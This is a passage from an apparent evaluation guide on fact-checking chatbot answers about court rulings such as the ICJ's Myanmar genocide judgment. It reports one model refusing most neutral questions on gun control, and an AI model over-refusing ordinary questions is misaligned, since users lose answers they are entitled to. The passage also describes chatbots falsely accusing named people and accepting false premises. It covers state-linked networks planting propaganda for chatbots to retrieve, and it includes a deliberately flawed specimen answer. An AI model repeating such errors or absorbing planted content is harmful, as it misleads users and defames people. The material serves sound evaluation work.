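The objection shows that the rule fails as a test of what happened. If the absence of a court ruling meant innocence, a state could protect its reputation by refusing jurisdiction. The objection is a much weaker reason to doubt the findings that courts have made. A conviction that rests on good evidence is not doubtful just because nobody has tried other suspects, and the ICJ's finding on Myanmar is no less accurate because Sudan could not get a hearing.

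A checker can require an answer to report the strongest finding available, name the body that made it and the standard of proof it applied, and say when no court has ruled. The reference answer should also record why no court has ruled. A case may be pending, as with Gaza, or the court may lack jurisdiction, as with the UAE. It may also be that nobody has brought a case, or that the events are older than the law. An answer to a historical question can then rest on the agreement of historians, which is good evidence of what happened and of how scholars classify it, as long as the answer makes clear that this is not a judicial finding.

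Some unfairness still remains. States that accept jurisdiction and have few powerful allies will receive more adverse judgments than states that reject jurisdiction and have powerful allies. A model that reports those judgments faithfully will therefore write "the court found" more often about the first group. Anyone testing a model for double standards has to account for this difference before attributing it to the model.

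## Checking an answer claim by claim

Once the reference answer is written, the checker splits the model's answer into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be true, false or unsupported on their own. This is more reliable than judging by overall impression, because a fluent paragraph about the Rohingya can seem accurate because ten of its facts are correct, even if it also contains an invented ruling. The checker sorts the claims into the same four kinds as the reference answer, marks each one against that answer, and then opens every source the model cites.

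### Splitting and marking

The sentence "On 19 November 2026 the UN's top court unanimously found Myanmar guilty of genocide" makes four claims: the court ruled on that day, it held Myanmar responsible for genocide, the finding was one of criminal guilt, and no judge voted against it. The first two are correct and the last two are wrong, which a single mark of "partly right" would not show.

The checker keeps qualifying words and attributions with their claims. "Putin probably approved the operation" needs different evidence from "Putin approved the operation," and "Myanmar maintains that its forces were fighting insurgents" is a claim about Myanmar's position, which is true even though the judges rejected the argument. If an answer mentions both the ICJ and the ICC, the checker replaces each "the court" with the name of the court it refers to, because the answer may have confused the two.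 The checker marks predictions and opinions differently, by whether the answer presents them as such.

Some claims will fall outside the reference answer. For example, a model might add that a delegation led by a minister, Ko Ko Hlaing, attended the reading of the judgment in The Hague. Outlook India reports this, so a few minutes' search is enough to mark the claim true. If a search turns up nothing, the claim should be marked "unsupported" rather than "false", because failing to find evidence for a claim doesn't disprove it.

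Sewon Min and colleagues used a similar method in 2023 for FActScore, which splits a generated biography into atomic facts and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators found that share to be 58 per cent for ChatGPT's biographies. The score does not measure what a biography leaves out, and omissions matter a great deal in answers about courts.

Citations need their own mark, separate from the mark for truth. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI research tools sold to American lawyers, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) distinguish correctness, which is whether a statement is true, from groundedness, which is whether the cited source supports it. If a true claim has a useless citation, the user can't verify it. A citation can also fully support a false claim when the source itself is wrong.

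### Five errors and how to spot them

| Error | What is wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The source, quotation, legal provision or ruling does not exist | The publisher has no such document, or the judgment has no such paragraph |
| Misgrounded | The source is real but does not support the claim | The cited passage concerns another point, another case or an earlier stage |
| Out of date | The claim was correct until something changed | The source is older than the latest event in the reference answer |
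| Overstated | The claim goes further than the finding | A "probably", an "alleged" or a condition has disappeared |
| Misleading by omission | Each sentence is true, but together they suggest something false | The reference answer has a line that the user needs and the model left out |

Fabrication is usually the easiest error to detect. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's research tool described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. The Myanmar judgment has 646 numbered paragraphs, so a quotation from paragraph 702 must be invented. A quotation from an opinion by Joan Donoghue in that judgment must also be invented, because she presided over the 2022 ruling but left the court in 2024, before the judgment. A dead link is weaker evidence of fabrication, because publishers move pages, so the checker should search for the exact title before calling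 a source fabricated.

Misgrounded claims, which cite a real source that doesn't support them, take longer to find because the link opens and the page is about the right subject. This error is especially likely with ICJ rulings, because rulings in the same case have similar titles and a sentence that is true of one may be false of another.

An out-of-date claim often comes from a reputable source. *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (IIMM, 2026), from the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar, reported in March that the judges had begun deliberating and would probably need at least several months. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect also said the final judgment was pending. Both were right at the time, but a chatbot that relies on either in December will say there is no ruling, even if the court has ruled by then. Magesh and colleagues found the same kind of error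 in Lexis+ AI, which applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

Overstatement often comes from shortening. According to Aceris Law, the court ordered Myanmar to conduct effective investigations, followed by prosecution and punishment where warranted. Shortening this to "The court ordered Myanmar to prosecute its generals" overstates the order, because the judges did not decide that any particular general must stand trial.

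Omission is the hardest error to mark because no sentence is wrong. Suppose a user asks whether the Rohingya can now go home, and the model replies that the ICJ has ordered Myanmar to let them return and that its rulings are binding. Both statements are true. But the court cannot enforce its rulings. If Myanmar doesn't comply, the only recourse is the UN Security Council, which according to Human Rights Watch has never used its power to give effect to an ICJ judgment. Human Rights Watch also says that the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group fighting the government, now controls most of Rakhine State. Without those facts, the user may think the Rohingya can return soon.

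Omission can also favour one side. The bench included two judges chosen by the parties, as the ICJ's rules allow. The Israeli news site Davar reports that The Gambia picked Navi Pillay and Myanmar picked Claus Kress. Pillay voted with the majority and Kress with the minority. An answer that mentions only Myanmar's choice of Kress makes the dissent look partisan, while one that mentions only The Gambia's choice of Pillay makes the majority look partisan. Without their two votes, the count would have been eight to five, so neither appointment decided the outcome.

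Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that such subtle errors are a greater risk than obvious inventions, because a confident tone can persuade experts as well as laypeople. They call this kind of output "careless speech". They don't measure the two risks, but their argument fits legal accountability questions well. A single search may expose a made-up judgment, but checking every link won't reveal that a true answer is lopsided.

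### A specimen answer, marked

The following answer is an invention for practice. No chatbot produced it, and its errors are deliberate.

> Insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts in Rakhine State in August 2017, and Myanmar's army began clearance operations. Security forces burned all or part of 392 villages, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia filed a case in November 2019. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice unanimously found Myanmar guilty of genocide. The ruling, which is final, also found that Myanmar had incited private individuals to commit genocide and ordered it to pay $2 billion in compensation.

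Suppose the answer has three links. The word "guilty" links to Regan's CNN report of the judgment, "unanimously" links to the ICJ's July 2022 press release, and the $2 billion figure links to a "UN Rohingya Compensation Order", which does not exist.

| Atomic claim | Kind | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents attacked at least 30 posts in August 2017 | What happened | True |
| The army began clearance operations | What happened | True |
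| Security forces burned all or part of 392 villages | Who did it | True |
| More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh | What happened | True |
| The Gambia filed its case in November 2019 | What happened | True |
| The ICJ ruled on 19 November 2026 | Decision | True |
| It held Myanmar responsible for genocide | Decision | True |
| The finding was one of guilt | Decision | False: a state's responsibility is not criminal |
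| The vote was unanimous | Decision | False: nine to six |
| The court found that Myanmar incited private individuals to genocide | Decision | False: rejected by fourteen to one |
| The court ordered compensation | Decision | True, for harm that restitution cannot repair |
| The sum is $2 billion | Decision | False: the court set no sum |
| The ruling is final | Decision | True |

The link for "guilty" does support the word, which is in the headline of Regan's story. Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths* also seems to confirm it, reporting that the court held Myanmar "guilty of 'genocidal intent'". But the checker has to read the court's ruling, which held the state responsible and convicted nobody. The specimen never makes that clear, so a reader could think the court had convicted Myanmar's commanders.

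"Unanimously" is a misgrounded claim. The January 2020 order for provisional measures was unanimous, and the International Court of Justice's July 2022 press release records unanimous votes to reject three of Myanmar's four preliminary objections. A system that retrieves either document will find the right court, the right parties and the word "unanimously", so it could easily make this mistake. The mistake also leaves out Myanmar's complaint about the split vote, which Africanews' *Myanmar rejects ICJ Rohingya genocide ruling as 'unfair'* (2026) reports.

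The incitement error takes more care to mark because the court made several findings about incitement. According to Aceris Law, the court found that the military had organised a coordinated Facebook network promoting hostility towards the Rohingya, and counted this as evidence of genocidal intent. Akin notes that it also found that Myanmar had failed to investigate and punish incitement, among other offences. But it rejected the claim that Myanmar had itself committed incitement. In the reasoning Davar quotes, the court said that some military posts were attempts to encourage violence against the Rohingya as a group, but it did not find that their authors wrote them with the specific intent to destroy the group, or that the audience understood them that way. An answer can therefore correctly say that the court found that the military spread hate speech, but not that it found Myanmar responsible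 for inciting genocide. This can be confirmed in paragraph 646 of the judgment, where the court sets out each decision with its vote.

The $2 billion figure is fabricated. The court ordered restitution first, including the return of refugees, and compensation only for damage that restitution cannot repair. According to the Mail & Guardian, Myanmar must propose the compensation in its report to the court. Any figure in an answer from 2026 must therefore come from someone other than the court, perhaps a campaigner or an economist, and the answer would have to name that person.

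One of the three links supports its claim, but the claim is false. Another opens a real page about an earlier ruling, and the third does not open. A checker who tested only whether the links opened would have passed two of them.

### Why the holding outweighs the background

Nine of the specimen's thirteen claims are true, or 69 per cent, but that figure is easy to misread. All five claims about the background are correct, but only four of the eight about the court's decision, which the user asked about, are. If the model had added seven more correct facts about the geography of Rakhine State, the share would have risen to sixteen out of twenty, or 80 per cent, without correcting any of the errors.

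The share also depends on how the checker splits the sentences. Someone who treats "found Myanmar guilty of genocide" as one claim and accepts the loose wording will get nine out of twelve, or 75 per cent. Two checkers can agree about every fact and still report different scores, so a published score should come with the list of claims it is based on.

A claim-by-claim score can be higher for an answer that gets the main point wrong. For the question "Did the ICJ find that Myanmar committed genocide?", an answer that gives twelve correct facts about the 2017 operations and then wrongly states that the court cleared Myanmar scores 92 per cent. The answer "Yes, by nine votes to six, in October 2026" scores only 67 per cent because the month is wrong, even though it correctly tells the user what the court decided.

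Correct background facts also reveal little about the model. The number of refugees appears in thousands of articles, so almost any chatbot will get it right. The vote on incitement appears in far fewer, and a user is much less likely to notice a mistake about it. A checker learns most from the claims that are both important and easy to get wrong.

A sensible rule is to first mark the claims that answer the user's question, and to fail the answer if any of them is false, whatever share of all its claims is true. A false claim that a named person committed a crime should also fail the answer, wherever it appears. The specimen answer fails if the question was "What did the court decide?", but its central claim is right if the question was "Has any court held Myanmar responsible for genocide?", although the rest is too unreliable to quote.

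This pass-or-fail rule loses information. An answer that invents a finding of incitement isn't as bad as one that reverses the main ruling, but both fail. The checker can recover most of that information by recording which claim caused the failure and reporting the share of claims that are true. Weighting the claims instead (say, five points for the holding and one for each background fact) also keeps more detail, but enough true background facts can still outweigh a false holding.

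### How often legal research tools make these errors

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of these errors in professional tools. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the temptation to change the questions or the scoring after seeing the results. They wrote more than 200 legal queries, submitted them to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and the general-purpose model GPT-4, and reviewed the outputs by hand.

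They score each response as a whole. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. It counts as incomplete if it fails to address the query or gives no citation for otherwise factual claims. By these definitions, the example above is hallucinated, however many of its claims are true. This is stricter than scoring the share of claims that are true, but it treats a wrong date and a wrong holding alike.

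Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60 per cent. The three tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, and Westlaw's did so nearly twice as often as the other two. All three did better than GPT-4, so searching a legal database evidently helped, but less than the sellers had promised. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

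The results for Ask Practical Law AI show why a low hallucination rate needs a second figure beside it, since a tool can avoid errors by not answering. When a query wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the US Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, the tool also accepted the premise and added further false information. This kind of failure matters for questions about contested events. A correct answer to "Why did the ICJ convict Min Aung Hlaing?", for example, has to begin by rejecting the premise that the court convicted him.

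These percentages are not everyday error rates, because the team designed its queries to expose weaknesses. The team also tested products from 2024, and the companies have since changed both the tools and the models inside them. Later evaluations point to improvement. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests models, published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialist research products and practising lawyers on about 200 questions of US law. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. ChatGPT roughly matched the specialist products on accuracy but scored about six points lower on the quality of its sources. Several of the largest legal publishers did not take part, so the comparison does not show how much Lexis's and Westlaw's own tools have improved.

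In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed realistic legal tasks with a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Both systems improved the quality of the work on most tasks. Students using the retrieval-based tool handed in about as much hallucinated material as students working without AI, but those using o1-preview handed in more. A stronger model may therefore improve the quality of a memo while also putting more false citations in it.

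All three studies concern American law, where commercial databases hold the cases and mark those that later courts have overruled. A free chatbot answering a question about an ICJ judgment may be working from news reports. The studies are good reason to check correctness and citations separately, but they cannot show how often a chatbot errs on questions about Myanmar or Srebrenica.

### False accusations against named people

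A wrong statement about a state's responsibility can distort a political debate, but a private person wrongly said to have committed a crime can lose their job or their safety, and may never learn that a chatbot was the source. Models are prone to making such false accusations because a name can appear next to a crime for many reasons. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on trials. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse, probably because his byline was on so many articles about them.

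For every claim that links a person to a crime, the checker should confirm that the source is about this person and not a namesake, then find the exact stage of the proceedings, such as an investigation, a request for a warrant, charges, or a conviction upheld on appeal. In 2017 a UN tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić of genocide at Srebrenica, and the conviction was upheld on appeal, so an answer may state it as fact. The ICC prosecutor has requested a warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, but the court has not issued one. An Argentine federal court did issue a warrant for him in February 2025, in a case about alleged crimes against the Rohingya, so an answer about his legal position should name the court. If the checker finds no source for an accusation, they should mark the claim "unsupported" but fail the answer just as if the claim were false.

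Courts and regulators have begun to deal with such statements, and they ask different questions about them. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and the journalist soon established that the claim was false and never published it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he could not recover damages.

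The Georgia court's judgment gives the warnings more weight than some scholars would. Wachter and colleagues, writing before the ruling, argue that such notices are easily missed and that people tend to believe fluent text anyway. The court considered one reader who had good reason to doubt the output. A user without access to the lawsuit would have been less able to notice the mistake, so the ruling does not establish that a disclaimer protects a company in every case.

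In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, the claimant alleges real losses. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025 because Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. He had sued other companies in the industry. According to Wolf River's complaint, the pages Google linked beneath the statement did not support it, which would make the statement misgrounded in the sense used above. Wolf River attributes cancelled contracts to the summary and seeks more than $100 million. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

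Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, and it mixed this with correct details such as his home town and the number of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority, citing the rule in European data-protection law that personal data must be accurate. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to correct the model. OpenAI responded that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT that did not yet have web search. The authority had announced no decision by the end of 2025.

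Holmen's complaint doesn't require showing that anyone believed the story or that he lost money, two requirements that were obstacles for Walters. noyb also argues that a disclaimer doesn't excuse inaccurate data. If regulators agree, the same false sentence could be lawful under Georgia's defamation law but unlawful under European data-protection law.

German courts have taken a stricter view of automated statements than the Georgia court did. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested the word "fraud" after a businessman's name. The court held that Google could be liable for such suggestions once it knew of the violation. Wachter and colleagues base part of their case for a legal duty of truth on this ruling. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about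 the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

A checker who finds a false accusation should save the full answer with the prompt, date, product version and any links, and report it to the company, because liability can depend on what the company knew. Anyone who publishes the test results should leave out the accused person's name unless that person has agreed to its use. Repeating the accusation, even as an example of an error, puts it back into the text that search engines index and future models are trained on.

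## Examining which sources the system retrieved

The specimen answer about Myanmar cited a 2022 press release for its false claim of a unanimous vote. Marking that citation as misgrounded doesn't show whether the search missed the 2026 judgment or the model had the judgment and misread it. A search that returns the wrong ruling for one user will probably return it for others. A model can also summarise its documents faithfully and still mislead, if they are out of date, partisan or copied from one another.

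### The four steps of retrieval

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a study of how documents change a model's stance, describes how a typical system works. The system turns the user's question into search queries and collects pages that may be relevant. It ranks the pages by topic, date and source credibility, and selects the passages closest in meaning to the question. The model then combines those passages into an answer, even where they contradict each other.

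Many systems compare meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Embeddings work well for finding the right subject but less well for telling apart two rulings in the same case. The table shows what can go wrong at each step with a question that contains a mistake, "Why did the ICJ convict Min Aung Hlaing?"

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
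|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into search terms | The terms include "convict", so the search favours pages that use the same loose wording |
| Ranking | Puts the results in order | Articles from before the judgment outrank the judgment itself |
| Selection | Chooses passages for the model | The passage on genocide gets in, but the one explaining that the case concerned a state does not |
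| Synthesis | Writes the answer | The model merges the ICJ's judgment with the ICC prosecutor's request for a warrant |

### How often the search is at fault

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on news only hours old, so the models could not rely on training text alone. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the team took the top stories from six BBC services (in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and had a language model write 25 questions for each service, 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Four chatbots answered more than 90 per cent correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0 per cent.

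In April the team put one day's questions to the chatbots with and without five answer options. Average accuracy was 86.9 per cent with the options and about 71 per cent without them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, Grok 4's by 13 and GPT-4o mini's by 22. The lower figures are the better guide to how a chatbot will handle an open question about a new judgment, because ordinary users don't supply answer options.

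Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The system had failed to find enough relevant material in 38.8 per cent of them. In another 32.7 per cent, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details, and had answered from that page. Only 3.3 per cent came from misreading the right source. All three models agreed on the cause in just over half of cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. But accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points when the team switched the search off, which also points to its importance.

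Hindi was the weakest language for every chatbot. Average accuracy was 79.3 per cent, against 88.9 to 91.3 per cent for the other five services. The models could read Hindi, but the search often gave them English pages instead. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. A model found an English shipping site that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. English Wikipedia was the site that the chatbots cited most often for Hindi questions. The team ran all its searches from American servers, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get. BBC Hindi also carries more local stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. (How the language of a question interacts with training text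 is a separate matter.)

The sailors example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The right answer came from a BBC article, so a model could be marked wrong for a figure that was correct under another definition or for another year. The same can happen with death tolls, because one source may count deaths in a single month and another may count deaths over a whole campaign. A checker should therefore establish what each source counted before marking either number false.

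Sometimes a good source is missing because the system is not allowed to read it. The BBC uses a robots.txt file to mark pages that automated crawlers should not visit, and it has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its reporting. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its responses, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this gap at least partly to how far each company respects such restrictions. If careful newspapers restrict crawlers and government outlets admit them, the sources available on a war will over-represent governments before the system ranks any of them.

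### Questions that contain a false premise

In a further test, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave a figure of 53 per cent, but it came from a different organisation. The model could reject the premise by choosing a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer".

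| Model | Ordinary questions right, all services | False-premise questions right | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions from the same four days, these models had scored between 88 and 96 per cent. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time and built its answer on it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet often flagged the false premise but still chose a wrong option, which is a smaller fault in practice because the user is at least warned. The test used only 100 English questions per model, all written to mislead, so it cannot show how often ordinary users get such answers. The results suggest that a checker should ask each accountability question in two forms, such as "Did the court convict him?" and "Why did the court convict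 him?"

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a more encouraging result from July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by people aligned with them. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

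NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met that standard about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though search engines faced a looser test, passing if just one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google objected to the method, arguing that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

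The results of the two tests probably differ so much because of the questions used. A false story about a bombed monastery attracts public rebuttals that a search can find, but few people will publish a correction about which think tank produced a percentage. Questions about legal accountability can be of either sort, so a chatbot may correctly answer whether the Srebrenica killings happened but misidentify the judges who dissented from a particular paragraph of a judgment.

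NPR's rule about the start of the answer is worth copying. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. A marker who gives full credit for that late caveat will pass an answer that misleads most of its readers.

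### When reliable reporting does not exist yet

Early in a war or after an attack, false claims often circulate before anyone has checked them. From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about such claims just before it published its own article on each claim. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok and a Gemini model presented a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. A Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks.

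Full Fact asked the questions again once its articles were online. Some models gave corrected answers and cited the new article, while others repeated the error. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor. The figure of 39 is a count, not an error rate, and every question concerned a claim already under suspicion. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel meant for programmers instead of the consumer apps. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retried the same claims on its website, the answers consistently debunked them.

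A checker can use the same before-and-after design around the date of a judgment, but asking once before and once after is not enough. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some changed from day to day, and the chatbots varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives the example of DeepSeek, which on 15 September named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A correction that appears the day after a ruling may therefore be due to chance, unless the answer cites the ruling or the correction persists.

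### How far one document can move an answer

The harm a bad document does depends on how strongly it influences the model's answers. Triedman and Shmatikov asked nine models neutrally worded questions about 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, varying the arguments supplied with each question. When Llama 3.1 405B received only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law, its answers opposed the law in every trial. Adding one argument in favour reduced that rate to 6.7 per cent. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted the stance by more than half on at least one issue. The arguments also affected whether a model answered at all. Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3 per cent of neutral questions about gun control but stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

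Complete reversals were unusual, however. On a scale from 0 to 100 that counts only changes of side, the models averaged between 5 and 11. Companies have since replaced the models tested. The study also covered matters of opinion, such as whether golf is a sport, so it is most relevant to accountability questions that are legally open. One forceful document is more likely to change a model's answer about whether Israel's conduct in Gaza is genocide than its answer about whether the ICJ has ruled. The user also has no settled answer to the genocide question against which to check the model's.

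### Listing the sources and who stands behind them

The checker should save the answer with all its links, then open each link and note the page's publisher and date. Some Gemini answers contain redirect links, which show the real page only when opened. The list of links may also be incomplete, since a system can read pages it doesn't cite. Suzgun and colleagues told every chatbot to cite its sources, yet Gemini 3 Pro and two others left out links in roughly one response in seven. Tech Brew (2025) describes an earlier BBC study that found sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers, compared with 24 per cent of ChatGPT's and 15 per cent of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

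An answer can include many links and still be inaccurate. GPT-5 gave links in 97.8 per cent of its responses but came fifth out of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and came third.

For each source, the checker then notes who owns or funds it and what that owner stands to gain or lose in the dispute. An answer about the burning of Rohingya villages might produce a list like this:

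| Source | Who is behind it | Stake in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ judgment | A United Nations court | None as a party |
| *Global New Light of Myanmar* | Myanmar's government | The accused party |
| Press statement from Banjul | The Gambia's government | Brought the case |
| Human Rights Watch report | A campaigning group that relies on private donors | Had called for Myanmar to be held to account |
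| AFP report | A news agency with some French state funding | No obvious one |

A source with a stake in what it reports may still be right, but the stake is a reason to look for confirmation. State funding does not always mean state control, so a checker needs evidence of who controls an outlet. NPR compared links with the State Media Monitor, a database from the Media and Journalism Research Center, and with lists of Russia-linked sites from CheckFirst, Recorded Future and the French government.

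### Is citing state media a fault?

*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a study that Forum AI published in May 2026. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In 35 per cent of responses to foreign-policy questions, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. ChatGPT did so 51 per cent of the time and Grok 44 per cent.

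Forum AI, a startup, graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from foreign-policy specialists. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, criticises AI companies for "grading their own homework", but her company's results depend on a grader it built itself. Anthropic has said it would welcome a chance to review the data. The study's other headline finding was that 90 per cent of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. The 35 per cent figure probably depends less on the grader's judgment than that finding does, because anyone can compare a list of links with a list of state outlets.

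Interpreting the 35 per cent is a more serious difficulty. A government's own newspaper is often the best evidence of that government's position, and an answer about Myanmar's reply to the ICJ would be worse without it. It is much weaker evidence of what soldiers did, unless it contains an admission. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ gave particular weight to high officials' statements acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state. In January 2018 Myanmar's military admitted that its soldiers had taken part in killing ten Rohingya men at the village of Inn Din, and described the victims as terrorists. This statement is good evidence that soldiers took part, but poor evidence for its description of the victims.

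An outlet's ownership also matters less when the owner has nothing at stake in the story. TRT, Turkey's state broadcaster, reported DeepSeek's mistake about the prime minister, and it has little reason to mislead anyone about a British test of chatbots. A checker should be more careful with TRT's coverage of the destruction of the Ottoman Armenians, since Turkey rejects the term genocide.

State outlets can do harm even in answers intended to be balanced. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded. This doesn't prove the sources caused the failures, because the hardest stories may be the ones that few other pages cover. NPR also found that chatbots and search engines linked to state outlets at largely similar rates.

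The total number of state-media links is a poor measure of fault. For each link, the checker should record which claim it supports and whether the answer names the government that runs the outlet. An answer can properly cite Myanmar's state newspaper for the sentence "Myanmar's state newspaper called the ruling unfair". If that newspaper is the only source for "Insurgents burned the village", the answer is at fault, and the checker should count the claim as unsupported.

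### Counting independent sources

In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ also warned that widespread reports of a fact may all come from one source, in which case they are no stronger as evidence than that source. Suppose an answer about the Myanmar vote has six links: the court's press release, three newspapers that printed the same AFP story, an encyclopaedia article based on one of those newspapers, and a statement from Myanmar's government. The six links have three origins. To find them, the checker looks for agency credits, repeated sentences and the earliest date, and traces each page back to whoever saw the event, read the document or made the statement.

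The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper Pravda, makes this counting harder. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of them copied from Russian state media, officials and influencers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to these sites in Wikipedia, notes that X users add to posts, and chatbot answers. An answer that cites a Pravda site, a Wikipedia article and a note on X may therefore rest on a single statement by a Russian official.

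### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that the network deliberately plants false claims where chatbots will retrieve them. They tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network, and 33 per cent of the answers repeated the claims. The network's low readership supports their view of its purpose. The Decoder reports that one Pravda site has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is surprisingly few if the network publishes so much for human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that had warned about the network a month earlier, calls the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda,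 aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, it describes the motive more cautiously as a "potential intent".

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids. A data void is a subject on which good sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. The team tested 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 responses. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim. Thirty-four responses (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

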